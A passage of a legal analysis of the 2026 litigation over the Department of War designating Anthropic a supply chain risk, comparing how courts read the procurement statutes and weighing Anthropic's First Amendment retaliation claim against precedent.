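Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but the word ordinarily means an opponent. "Any person" plainly includes an American company that wishes the government well. "Subvert" means to undermine. "Manipulate" can mean to handle something, as a crane operator manipulates a load, or to control someone deceptively, as a swindler manipulates a victim. The parties to the D.C. Circuit case argued mainly over which sense Congress meant.

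Under either law, the supplier itself can be blameless. If a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated a chip factory, the government can exclude the chips even if the factory's owner is a victim. But the government's theory about Anthropic was that the company itself might interfere with Claude. It never suggested that anyone had infiltrated Anthropic.

The two laws also affect other contractors to different extents. An exclusion under Section 3252 covers national security systems and the technology that goes into them, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists further limits that the Justice Department acknowledged in the California case. Contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other agencies, and could even use it under a general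 license to write software for a DoW national security system. The government's lawyers said DoW might forbid that last use too, but not under this designation.

Section 4713 lets an agency bar its own contracts with a supplier and any subcontract that uses the supplier to perform work for the agency, but its practical effect may be wider. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with both military and civilian customers may find it simpler to drop a product than to prove that nobody on the military side is using it.

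### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

In April the D.C. Circuit panel had left open what counts as a supply chain risk under Section 4713, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. By September two of the three judges had an answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will and will not do.
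2. Shaping a product's behavior in this way manipulates its design or operation.
3. A model that its developer has trained to decline certain tasks may deny the Department a function it needs.
4. The statute does not ask why the developer does this.

It follows that Claude can present a supply chain risk even if Anthropic is loyal and open about everything it does.

Anthropic advertises that training shapes Claude, so it could hardly dispute the point. It argued instead that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" that would let it interfere with a model once the Department was using it. The majority replied that each new version brings new training, and that the Department could not rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A model that nobody can alter would be safe from interference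 but would soon be out of date.

The next two steps depend on dictionary meanings. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning involves deceit. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on *what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

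There are strong arguments for this reading. An officer whose software won't carry out a lawful order in the middle of an operation has the same problem whether the programmer was a spy or objected to war. Congress also had the 2010 definition to work from in 2018 and used broader words in three places, including "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". That gives a court reason to think Congress meant to cover more. And the word "maliciously" modifies only one verb in the list, which suggests that Congress chose not to require malice for the others.

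The weakness of the majority's reading is that it covers almost every supplier. Every software company skillfully arranges how its product operates, and nearly every product refuses to do something. Under the majority's definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to help make nerve gas, and so does every competitor with a similar rule. The Secretary could then choose among suppliers freely, limited only by the written findings and the court's review of the evidence.

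It is also unclear how much the contract itself mattered to the statutory holding. Signing a usage restriction does not change the model, yet the majority said in addressing Anthropic's free speech claim that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as Reason reported. These points are consistent if the refused clause served as evidence, because a company that will not permit a use by contract might later train its model to refuse that use, or might already have done so. On that view, a usage restriction is not itself a supply chain risk, but it can be the reason an official finds one in the developer's control over training.

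### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought that Anthropic's conduct fell outside the definition. Her main argument relied on an old rule of interpretation, that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. For example, if a law punishes anyone who will "forge, falsify, or otherwise alter" a passport, few people would apply it to a clerk who corrects a misspelled name with permission. The rule does not fit every list. If a museum sign forbids visitors to "scratch, smear, or otherwise touch" the paintings, "touch" keeps its full meaning, because scratching and smearing are just examples of touching. Henderson applied the rule to Section 4713. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover other hostile acts. In her view, the law covers only intentionally subversive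 acts carried out "through deceptive means".

The phrase "any person" fits this reading better than it may seem to. It widens the class of people who can create the risk to include a disgruntled American engineer as well as a Russian agent, but it does not define what they must do. "Extract data" fits less well, because a program can collect its users' data openly, under terms they have accepted, and still create the exposure that worried Congress about foreign technology. Henderson would presumably reply that in a list like this one, extracting data means stealing it.

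She also relied on legislative history (committee reports and similar records of what lawmakers intended) and concluded that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the same criticism, faulting the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats. Such history is suggestive at best. Legislators often write a law with one target in mind but choose words that cover others, and many judges will not let a committee report narrow a broad text.

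Henderson's warning about consequences is harder to answer. She wrote that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". She argued that, under the majority's logic, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department found unreasonable posed "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product.

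Software licenses routinely limit copying, reverse engineering and the number of users, and a purchaser who dislikes the terms normally bargains or goes elsewhere. A supplier finds it harder to refuse a purchaser's demands if the purchaser can also shut it out of its other customers' defense work. Anthropic makes this argument in its rehearing petition, contending that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

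Henderson had signaled her view at the May argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she could see no evidence of "maliciousness". Michael had tried to find some in his risk memorandum, which called Anthropic a "hostile party". Henderson's reading would have required that description to be true, while the majority's did not require the government to defend it.

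### Why the same conduct fell outside Section 3252

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms by themselves met the older definition. He wrote that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by insisting on restrictions beyond those in the law, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk".

Judge Lin rejected that argument because she read the text of Section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also rejected the government's fallback argument that Anthropic might eventually turn to sabotage. She reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular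 contracting terms".

She also noted that procurement law already has procedures for suspending or debarring contractors, which include notice and a hearing. If officials could call any difficult supplier an adversary, they could avoid those procedures.

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It could say so because it read the two laws as setting different tests. Under Section 3252, a court must find some reason to fear subversion by an adversary, and a company's open refusal to sign a clause is poor evidence of that. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, a court need only find that someone may control a product in a way that withholds a function. On the same facts, Anthropic could therefore be a supply chain risk under Section 4713 but not under Section 3252.

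If this distinction stands, the government has little reason to rely on Section 3252 against an AI developer again. Section 4713 has the broader definition, and the only court that can review its use has set a precedent that favors the government. The main disadvantage of Section 4713 for officials is that they must normally give notice before using it.

Neither statute supported the ban in Hegseth's February 27 post, which barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business. The government conceded in California that no law authorized the ban, and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin was not persuaded. A Cabinet secretary had issued an order effective immediately, and the Department could enforce it quietly by giving its next contract to someone else. Several law firms had sent clients alerts about their dealings with Anthropic, and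 at the March hearing the government's lawyer had declined to agree to an order blocking the ban. The concession made this the easiest statutory question in the dispute. Even under the September majority's reading, section 4713 lets an agency control who works on its own contracts but not whom its contractors do business with elsewhere.

### Less intrusive measures

Different definitions cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about alternatives to exclusion, since both laws require the same finding on that point.

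Several such measures were conceivable. The Department could have stopped buying Claude but let other contractors keep using it. It could have barred Claude from weapons and intelligence systems but allowed it for office work. Or it could have required each version to pass the same tests before approving it.

Lin found that Hegseth had recited the statutory phrase without any sign that he or anyone else had considered an alternative. The government told her that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. She answered that this concern did not appear in Michael's memorandum, and that ordinary regulations already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has debarred. Her answer is only partly convincing, because the regulation exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include an AI model, and applies only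 once the government has found grounds to suspend or debar the company. But the Department had the burden of explaining such gaps, and it did not address them in its record.

The September majority was more forgiving. It thought the Secretary could prefer "making a clean break" to the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by every prime contractor. The word "reasonably" gives this some support, since a measure that takes two years and a hundred auditors may not be reasonably available to a department at war. A rule that permits only some uses is also hard to police, because AI models are general-purpose and a contractor may use the same one to check spelling and to analyze targets.

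Still, a clean break is always quicker than an inquiry, so the majority's reasoning would excuse an official from considering alternatives in almost any case. The Department was also less hurried than the phrase implies, because it gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic objected in its March motion for a stay that the Department wanted Claude for up to six more months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case. The full D.C. Circuit could accept the majority's broad definition and still reverse on this ground, by holding that the finding must be supported by reasons. That would be a narrower loss for the government, because the Secretary could try again with a better explanation.

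### Four suppliers

The readings are easier to compare on simpler products.

Suppose a company sells the Department mapping software under a license that forbids using it to plan strikes on dams. The software does not block this use, and the company cannot see how anyone uses it. Lin and Henderson would both call this a contract dispute, not a supply chain risk. The majority's position is less certain. A license does not "arrange, operate, or control" the software, which will keep working if an officer ignores the license. But if the company issues regular updates, an official could reason that the next one might block the forbidden use. Henderson plainly feared that the majority's reasoning would cover this supplier. A court that wanted to limit the September decision could hold that a restriction can be a supply chain risk only if the supplier has some technical means of enforcing it.

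A second company sells an image-analysis model that it has trained not to identify faces in crowds, and says so on the first page of the manual. The company falls within the majority's definition because it has designed the model to withhold a function. It falls outside Henderson's because it has deceived no one. Lin's reading of Section 3252 also excludes it. The Department may still have good reason not to want the model, particularly if the refusals are erratic and the model sometimes mistakes a row of tanks for a crowd. At the May argument, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Law reported. Ordinary purchasing rules would let the Department reject such a model for performing badly. The judges disagree about whether the Department can also treat the design choice as a security threat and keep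 the model out of other companies' work.

The third supplier makes navigation software for drones and can switch it off remotely if a customer stops paying. The majority would readily call this a supply chain risk, since the power to switch off a drone is a power to deny its operation. The case is harder for Lin and Henderson. If the contract discloses the switch and the company uses it only for unpaid bills, it is an ordinary commercial safeguard. But suppose the company announces that it will disable the drones tomorrow because it objects to a war. A reading that covers only covert or deceptive acts might not reach this, because the company has hidden nothing, yet the danger to soldiers is as great as if a spy had planted the switch. Either judge could sensibly call a deliberate shutdown in combat "sabotage", a word that does not always imply secrecy. Openness would then not be a complete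 defense, and the supplier's willingness to disrupt an operation under way would matter too.

The last supplier hides a defect. If its engineers planted the defect for a foreign government, every reading covers the case, which is the one Congress had most clearly in mind. If the defect is an honest mistake that the sales department concealed to protect a contract, coverage is much less clear. Nobody sabotaged the product, and a greedy supplier is not obviously an adversary. Even the majority's dictionary definition fits badly, because nobody skillfully arranged an accidental flaw. Based on the words alone, the September reading covers the company with the candid manual more securely than the company that lied about a bug. That is an odd result for a security law, although the government has other remedies against the liar, including fraud claims and debarment.

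### Other statutes that did not reach the act

Companies have defeated security and emergency measures in court before by arguing that the statute did not authorize what the government did. This argument is attractive because a judge can accept it without doubting that the danger is real.

TikTok won in this way in 2020. President Trump had declared the app a threat because of its Chinese owner, relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Commerce Department then barred app stores from offering TikTok and, from a later date, barred companies from providing hosting and other services that kept it running. But the 1977 law does not let a President regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as films and photographs, or personal communications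 that transfer nothing of value.

In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols of the federal trial court in Washington blocked the app-store ban in September 2020, hours before it was due to begin. He accepted that the government had ample evidence of a threat from China, but held that TikTok would probably still win. Its users shared videos and messages of the kind the exceptions protect, and the government could not avoid the exceptions by regulating the businesses that carried them. In December he blocked the remaining restrictions too, partly because the Department had not adequately considered obvious alternatives. By then, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania had reached a similar conclusion about the statute in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three TikTok creators. These rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court had decided whether the judges were right when President Biden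 withdrew the orders in 2021.

The Supreme Court read the same 1977 law narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, a week before Hegseth's post. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world. The statute lets a President "regulate" importation, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts observed that the statute lists many powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that tariffs are a traditional means of regulating imports and that it would be strange to let a President block all imports from a country but not tax them.

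Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Kagan's approach is more useful to an AI developer because excluding one supplier from defense work is a much smaller matter than taxing imports from around the world, and a court might not consider it a major question.

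Anthropic's argument resembles the tariff case more than the TikTok cases. TikTok could point to an express exception, but Section 4713 has none for American companies or for restrictions a supplier states openly. As in the tariff case, the outcome depends on how broadly to read one general verb among several more specific ones. Because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, the justices had reason to doubt that Congress had given that power away in the word "regulate". Choosing suppliers for the armed forces, by contrast, is ordinary executive work, and a judge who starts from that assumption will be less suspicious of a broad reading of "manipulate". Since *Loper Bright*, the full D.C. Circuit would have to decide for itself what "manipulate" means.

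Congress can undo a victory of this kind by passing a new law. Four years after TikTok won in the trial courts, Congress passed a law aimed directly at the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Congress could likewise settle the argument over Section 4713 either way, by amending it to require hostile intent or to state that a supplier's refusal to allow lawful uses is a supply chain risk.

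## Refusing a contract term and being punished for speech

Officials may not use a procurement law to punish a supplier for its speech, even if the law covers the supplier's conduct. Since *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court has held that the government may not deny people a benefit because of their speech, even if it could deny the benefit for almost any other reason.

The First Amendment does not ordinarily protect a refusal to sell on the buyer's terms. Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term and publicly criticized the Department of War's position during the same weeks, partly in the same statements. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for the criticism, but the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department had acted because of the refusal.

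### What a company must prove

A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something harsh enough to deter others from speaking, and that the government acted because of the speech. The Ninth Circuit's test for the second element is whether the action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", so a company that keeps giving interviews can still sue.

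Causation is usually the hard part, because officials often have several reasons for what they do. The leading case is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his principal's memorandum on how teachers should dress. He had also made an obscene gesture to two students. The school board cited both incidents when it declined to rehire him. The Supreme Court held that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have let him go anyway, since otherwise an employee who was about to lose his job could keep it by speaking publicly.

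To meet that burden, the government must show that it would have acted for a lawful reason alone, not just that it could have. Suppose a city inspector finds broken freezers in ten restaurants, and the city closes only the one whose owner has been criticizing the mayor. The broken freezer would have justified the closure, but the city's decision to leave the other nine open suggests that it would not have closed this restaurant for that reason alone.

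### Refusing and explaining the refusal

In California, the government argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", because Anthropic's statements concerned a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, relying partly on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated public-sector unions' bargaining over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. The D.C. Circuit majority also wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety (quoted in *Reason*). It accepted that the exclusion was serious enough to support a claim, so the two courts disagreed only about causation.

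Neither court held that declining to sign was itself protected. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a law professor's essay on Dorf on Law, argued that declining was not speech but that a retaliation claim could still succeed. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026) proposed a compelled-speech argument that the company had not raised.

The retaliation claim fails if the Department excluded Anthropic only because it would not sign, however harsh the exclusion. But if the Department would not have excluded the company without Amodei's public statements, the exclusion is unlawful even though the contract dispute was real.

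A public refusal is hard to classify because it both rejects a contract term and expresses a view. Amodei's February 26 statement turned down the Department's terms and argued that AI can, in some cases, undermine democratic values. Lin held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it told the Department its red lines and the reasons for them, "privately and publicly". Read literally, that holding gives almost any supplier that explains a refusal a basis for a free speech claim, but the supplier must still show that the explanation, and not the refusal, caused the penalty.

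The government may also use a company's words as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors can use a defendant's statements to prove motive. Similarly, if a developer's chief executive says in an interview that the company will disable its model if the President orders a certain strike, the Department can exclude the model because of the danger the interview revealed. The government's best defense of its complaints about Anthropic's publicity is that they concerned how the company would behave as a supplier. But officials objected to the publicity itself and did not identify any statement in which Anthropic threatened to interfere with a model.

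### Judge Lin's evidence of retaliation

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* notes that in March Lin had already called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she also had the government's administrative record, and she relied on the timing, the wording of the two February 27 posts and the contents of Michael's memorandum.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no discussion of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute reached the press. By then the usage restrictions had been in place for two years. Hegseth first threatened a designation after weeks of news coverage, and the government announced its measures the day after Amodei's public statement.

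*Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation* (Calvert, 2026) predicted before the first ruling that Trump's and Hegseth's posts would help the company. Both posts accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Department, and Hegseth's also condemned its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help the Department change suppliers. That reading fits Hegseth's post, which also complained of "virtue-signaling". It fits Trump's less well, because his complaint that the company was trying to force the Department to obey its terms of service was about the contract.

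Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence because it was supposed to explain the security risk. He described a risk that grew in four stages. In his account, Anthropic first insisted on its terms, then sought an approval role in operations. Next it used the negotiations for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leadership questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin treated the passages about publicity as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation. She overstated their role when she said the memorandum rested "principally" on them, because two of the four stages concern the contract and another concerns a private remark to a vendor. But Anthropic had to show only that speech was a substantial factor, and Michael came close to admitting that by listing press statements among his reasons.

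The burden then shifted to the government, which argued that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin first answered that, by the government's own account, Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She concluded that the company could not have escaped the measures by signing. This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning, because Hegseth had made the threat conditional on a refusal and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts on March 4. A signature might well have ended the matter. But the government's position is also awkward, because if the danger lies in Anthropic's control over training, signing would not remove it, and it is odd that a refusal to sign would reveal it.

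Lin's other answers are more persuasive. The government said it had lost trust in Anthropic during the private talks, and cited an email in which Michael mentioned trust. Lin pointed out that he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department. The government also argued that it would have stopped negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if they had been the problem. Lin thought officials had been working privately toward a deal while preparing a public punishment. On her reading, they might have signed quietly once they had made an example of the company.

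The government also relied on a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about their own agreement was false. But the article that published the message appeared on March 4, according to the government's own index, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations. Nothing suggested that officials had seen the message earlier, so it could not explain their decision.

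Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and retaliated against it for petitioning the government. Those claims could still matter if an appeals court rejected her findings on motive.

### The majority's case for the refusal

The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, relying mainly on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Department took no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025. The Department awarded the company the July 2025 contract and later sought to expand the relationship. It kept negotiating after Amodei's January 2026 essay and acted against Anthropic only after the company had finally turned down the contract term.

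This is a serious argument, because Anthropic had advocated for years without being penalized, and the penalty came within days of its final refusal. Hegseth had also named the consequence and the deadline on February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement, so that threat cannot have been retaliation for the statement. The majority read Hegseth's February 27 post the same way. It said that, beneath the insults, he was complaining that Anthropic would not give the Department full access to its models for lawful purposes.

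The panel had leaned this way from the start. In its April order, which Reason (2026) reproduced, it said the refusal had prompted the Department's action and found no showing that the government had chilled Anthropic's speech during the litigation.

But the public discussion also changed in February. The earlier advocacy was mostly about AI in general. By the middle of the month, newspapers were reporting a dispute between one supplier and the Department, and Amodei was discussing the issues with the *New York Times*. An official could ignore an essay on democracy and still resent a supplier that argues with his department in the press. The majority's passage on causation goes from the January essay to the February 24 meeting without mentioning the interview.

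The sequence is also a better explanation of why the Department acted than of what it chose to do. A refusal gives a buyer an obvious reason to end a contract, but a less obvious reason to also declare the seller a security risk and keep it out of other companies' work. The refusal might have caused the break, while anger at the publicity determined how severe the response was. Lin considered that possibility, but the majority's passage on causation does not address it.

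That passage also omits Michael's complaints about the press, which are the company's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the majority found no retaliatory intent despite the Department's own words, and contrasts this with Lin's finding of direct evidence. The full court could accept the majority's chronology and still hold that the panel should have addressed the memorandum.

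### Why the courts disagreed

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered both posts together with the Section 3252 designation, as the government agreed she should. The posts were the broadest and most hostile measures, and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic alone suggests a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion and considered Hegseth's post only as evidence of why he had ordered that exclusion.

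This is only a partial explanation, because Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 determination, and Michael's memorandum was the stated basis for both. The courts disagreed about the same officials' motives for two very similar decisions.

The judges' readings of the statutes may have affected how they saw those motives. Lin had concluded that Anthropic's conduct fell outside Section 3252, which made it easier to suspect that the security finding was a pretext. The majority had concluded that Section 4713 covered the company's control over Claude, so it already had a lawful explanation for the exclusion.

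Differences in the evidence seem less important. Lin held that constitutional claims are not limited to the administrative record, and she used declarations from Anthropic's executives. But the D.C. Circuit also had declarations from the company, and both courts knew the main events.

The burden of proof probably mattered more. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial factor, the government had to prove it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority said Anthropic had to prove causation, found that it had not, and stopped there. If the evidence of motive is evenly balanced, the government loses under Lin's approach and wins under the majority's. Since *Mt. Healthy* binds both courts, the full D.C. Circuit would have to put the burden on the government if it found the press complaints had helped motivate the exclusion. Even then the government would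 have a respectable case, because Hegseth's ultimatum shows he was prepared to designate Anthropic for refusing.

The government can also use the disagreement to challenge Lin's judgment. Two appellate judges have since found that the refusal caused a closely related decision, so the government can argue that the cause was in genuine dispute and at least needed a trial. Anthropic can answer that those judges were not reviewing the posts or the ban on contractors.

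### The government as buyer and as sovereign

Courts give the government more room to respond to speech when it is managing its own workforce or contracts. The rule began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which an Illinois school board had fired a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a newspaper to criticize how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for Pickering but said courts should balance an employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running an efficient service. A press secretary who attacks the policies she is supposed to defend has much weaker protection than Pickering, because she can no longer do her job.

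*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this test to independent contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and regularly criticized its commissioners in the local press, and they ended his contract. The Court held, seven to two, that he could sue for retaliation, but that judges should apply the *Pickering* balance and defer to the government's interests as a contracting party. The Court left open whether a company with no existing contract could bring the same claim, which could matter to a developer bidding for defense work for the first time.

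The looser test sometimes makes sense for an AI supplier. If a developer's engineers work every day with a military unit and its chief executive publicly ridicules the commander, cooperation may suffer even if the model works perfectly. The Department might then lawfully decline to renew the contract, although the government could not penalize a private citizen for saying the same things.

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings went beyond managing a contract and were uses of sovereign power. She added that making a public example of a company is a way of regulating everyone who sees it. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that measures other than keeping or ending a contract fall outside the *Pickering* test.

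The Section 4713 exclusion is harder to classify. An exclusion limited to the Department's own supply chain resembles a homeowner telling a builder not to install a certain brand of pipe. The homeowner is acting as a buyer, even though the pipe maker loses a sale to the builder. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic is more like forbidding the builder to use that brand in any house, which is closer to a power to regulate the market. This supports treating the exclusion more leniently than the ban, although the formal security label also harms the supplier in ways that an ordinary purchasing decision does not.

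Lin said that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*. She reasoned that the company had spoken about the limits of government AI use, not just about one contract, and that the measures went far beyond what was needed to guard against a corrupted model, reaching even agencies with no national security role. She also thought that the government's continued dealings with Anthropic contradicted its stated fear. Her point about breadth is compelling for the two posts, but the balance would be closer for an exclusion limited to military work.

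Pressure on third parties is different, as *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) shows. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, pushed insurers and banks to stop dealing with the gun-rights group after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. It said she had offered to be lenient about an insurance market's unrelated violations if the market cut back its business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

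Vullo argued that she was enforcing insurance law against business practices, not speech, and some of the NRA-endorsed policies did break the law. The Court said this did not allow her to use her power over insurers to suppress the group's advocacy. Lin relied on the case to reject the government's claim that a dispute about business terms could not involve speech. The case helps a developer even more when officials tell contractors to stop working with that developer. However, the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true, and a lower court later held that Vullo was immune from damages. Officials may also criticize a company and try to persuade others to avoid it, as long as they do not coerce them.

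### Hostile remarks and a real security reason

An official's hostile writing is not enough by itself for a company to win. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit case that Lin distinguished, the challenged order ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national security grounds. In its talking points, the White House criticized unions for opposing the President's agenda. The order itself contained no such remarks, and the court concluded that the President would have issued it even without any wish to retaliate.

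Lin distinguished the measures against Anthropic as hostile on their face. That is clearly true of the posts, but less clearly true of the formal designation, because its most damaging language was in a supporting memorandum. In any Ninth Circuit appeal, the government could therefore defend the designation separately, as a security decision accompanied by some hostile remarks. Anthropic would reply that talking points only promote an order, whereas Michael's memorandum gave the reasons for the designation.

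The cases about President Trump's 2025 orders against law firms are at the other extreme. The orders targeted firms associated with his political rivals and sought, among other things, to revoke lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported that the orders also sought to make federal contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. Some firms made deals with the administration, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won in the trial courts.

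The law firms had not refused any contract term that could explain the orders. WilmerHale's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that Trump had punished the firm for representing clients and causes he disliked and expressing views he disagreed with, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). A developer that also hasn't refused such a term is in a much better position than one that both criticized publicly and refused to supply.

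The government's appeals are before the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop them, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue. At the argument on May 14, the government said that courts cannot review a President's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that the government applied this even to a clearance revoked because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* said afterward that the judges would probably rule within weeks, but they do not appear to have ruled yet.

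In a supporting brief in those appeals, the Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, argues that a retaliatory motive invalidates every part of an order, including parts the government could otherwise have adopted lawfully. If the court agreed, a developer could challenge a narrow exclusion by showing that it was part of a wider campaign of punishment. The developer would still have to prove the motive, which Anthropic failed to do before the September panel. A ruling that courts cannot review clearance decisions would instead leave officials a way to punish a developer that depends on classified work, even if its retaliation claim was otherwise strong.

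### Three developers

Suppose the Department demands "all lawful uses" from three developers that already supply it with models.

If a developer replies in a single sentence that it cannot accept a contract clause, says nothing in public, and is then excluded by the Department under Section 4713, it has almost no retaliation claim in either court because it has barely spoken. It can still argue that the statute does not cover its conduct or that the Department skipped required procedures. It therefore has fewer constitutional arguments than a developer that took the dispute to the newspapers, which is an odd result of a rule that protects speech but not refusals.

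The Department's treatment of a developer that refused a contract term but stayed silent would be valuable evidence in an outspoken developer's case. If the Department only let the silent developer's contract expire, the outspoken one could argue that it received a harsher penalty because it spoke. If the Department excluded both, the government would have good evidence that it would have acted regardless of the speech. Neither court had such a comparison in Anthropic's case. Hegseth said in February that the Department's other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

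If another developer signed the clause, its chief executive then wrote an article arguing that the military should not use AI to monitor Americans, and the Department excluded the company the next week, the company would have a strong claim in either court. The September majority's explanation would not apply, because the company had not refused a term. Even Thayer, who supported the government against Anthropic, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". The Department could still point to evidence of a real risk, such as a plan by the company to sabotage a model, but disagreement with a policy is not evidence of sabotage. If the Department only declined to renew the contract, a court would probably apply the *Pickering* balance and might uphold the decision if the article had seriously disrupted the work.

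The last developer refuses the clause and attacks the Department in public, as Anthropic did. The outcome depends heavily on what officials do and write. If the Department ends its own contract with a short letter about the missing term, the developer will probably lose in any court. If officials denounce its ideology, cite its press statements as a security concern and tell unrelated businesses to avoid it, Lin's reasoning favors the developer. The developer may still lose in the D.C. Circuit, under the September decision, if it challenges an exclusion that closely follows its refusal.

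An official who wants to punish a critic could demand a term the company is known to oppose, wait for it to refuse, and then cite the refusal as grounds for the penalty. A court that looked only at the refusal would miss the reason for the demand. Anthropic's case does not fit this pattern well, because Hegseth's January memorandum required the term in every AI contract. If the Department demanded a term only from a developer that had criticized it, the demand would be evidence of retaliation.

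## Notice, urgency and the right to respond

A developer may be able to prove that an official never heard its side even if it cannot prove why the official acted. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and this protection extends to companies. Judge Lin held in August that the government violated due process by acting against Anthropic without warning. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed in September because the company had a chance to respond after the exclusion took effect.

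### What the Constitution protects

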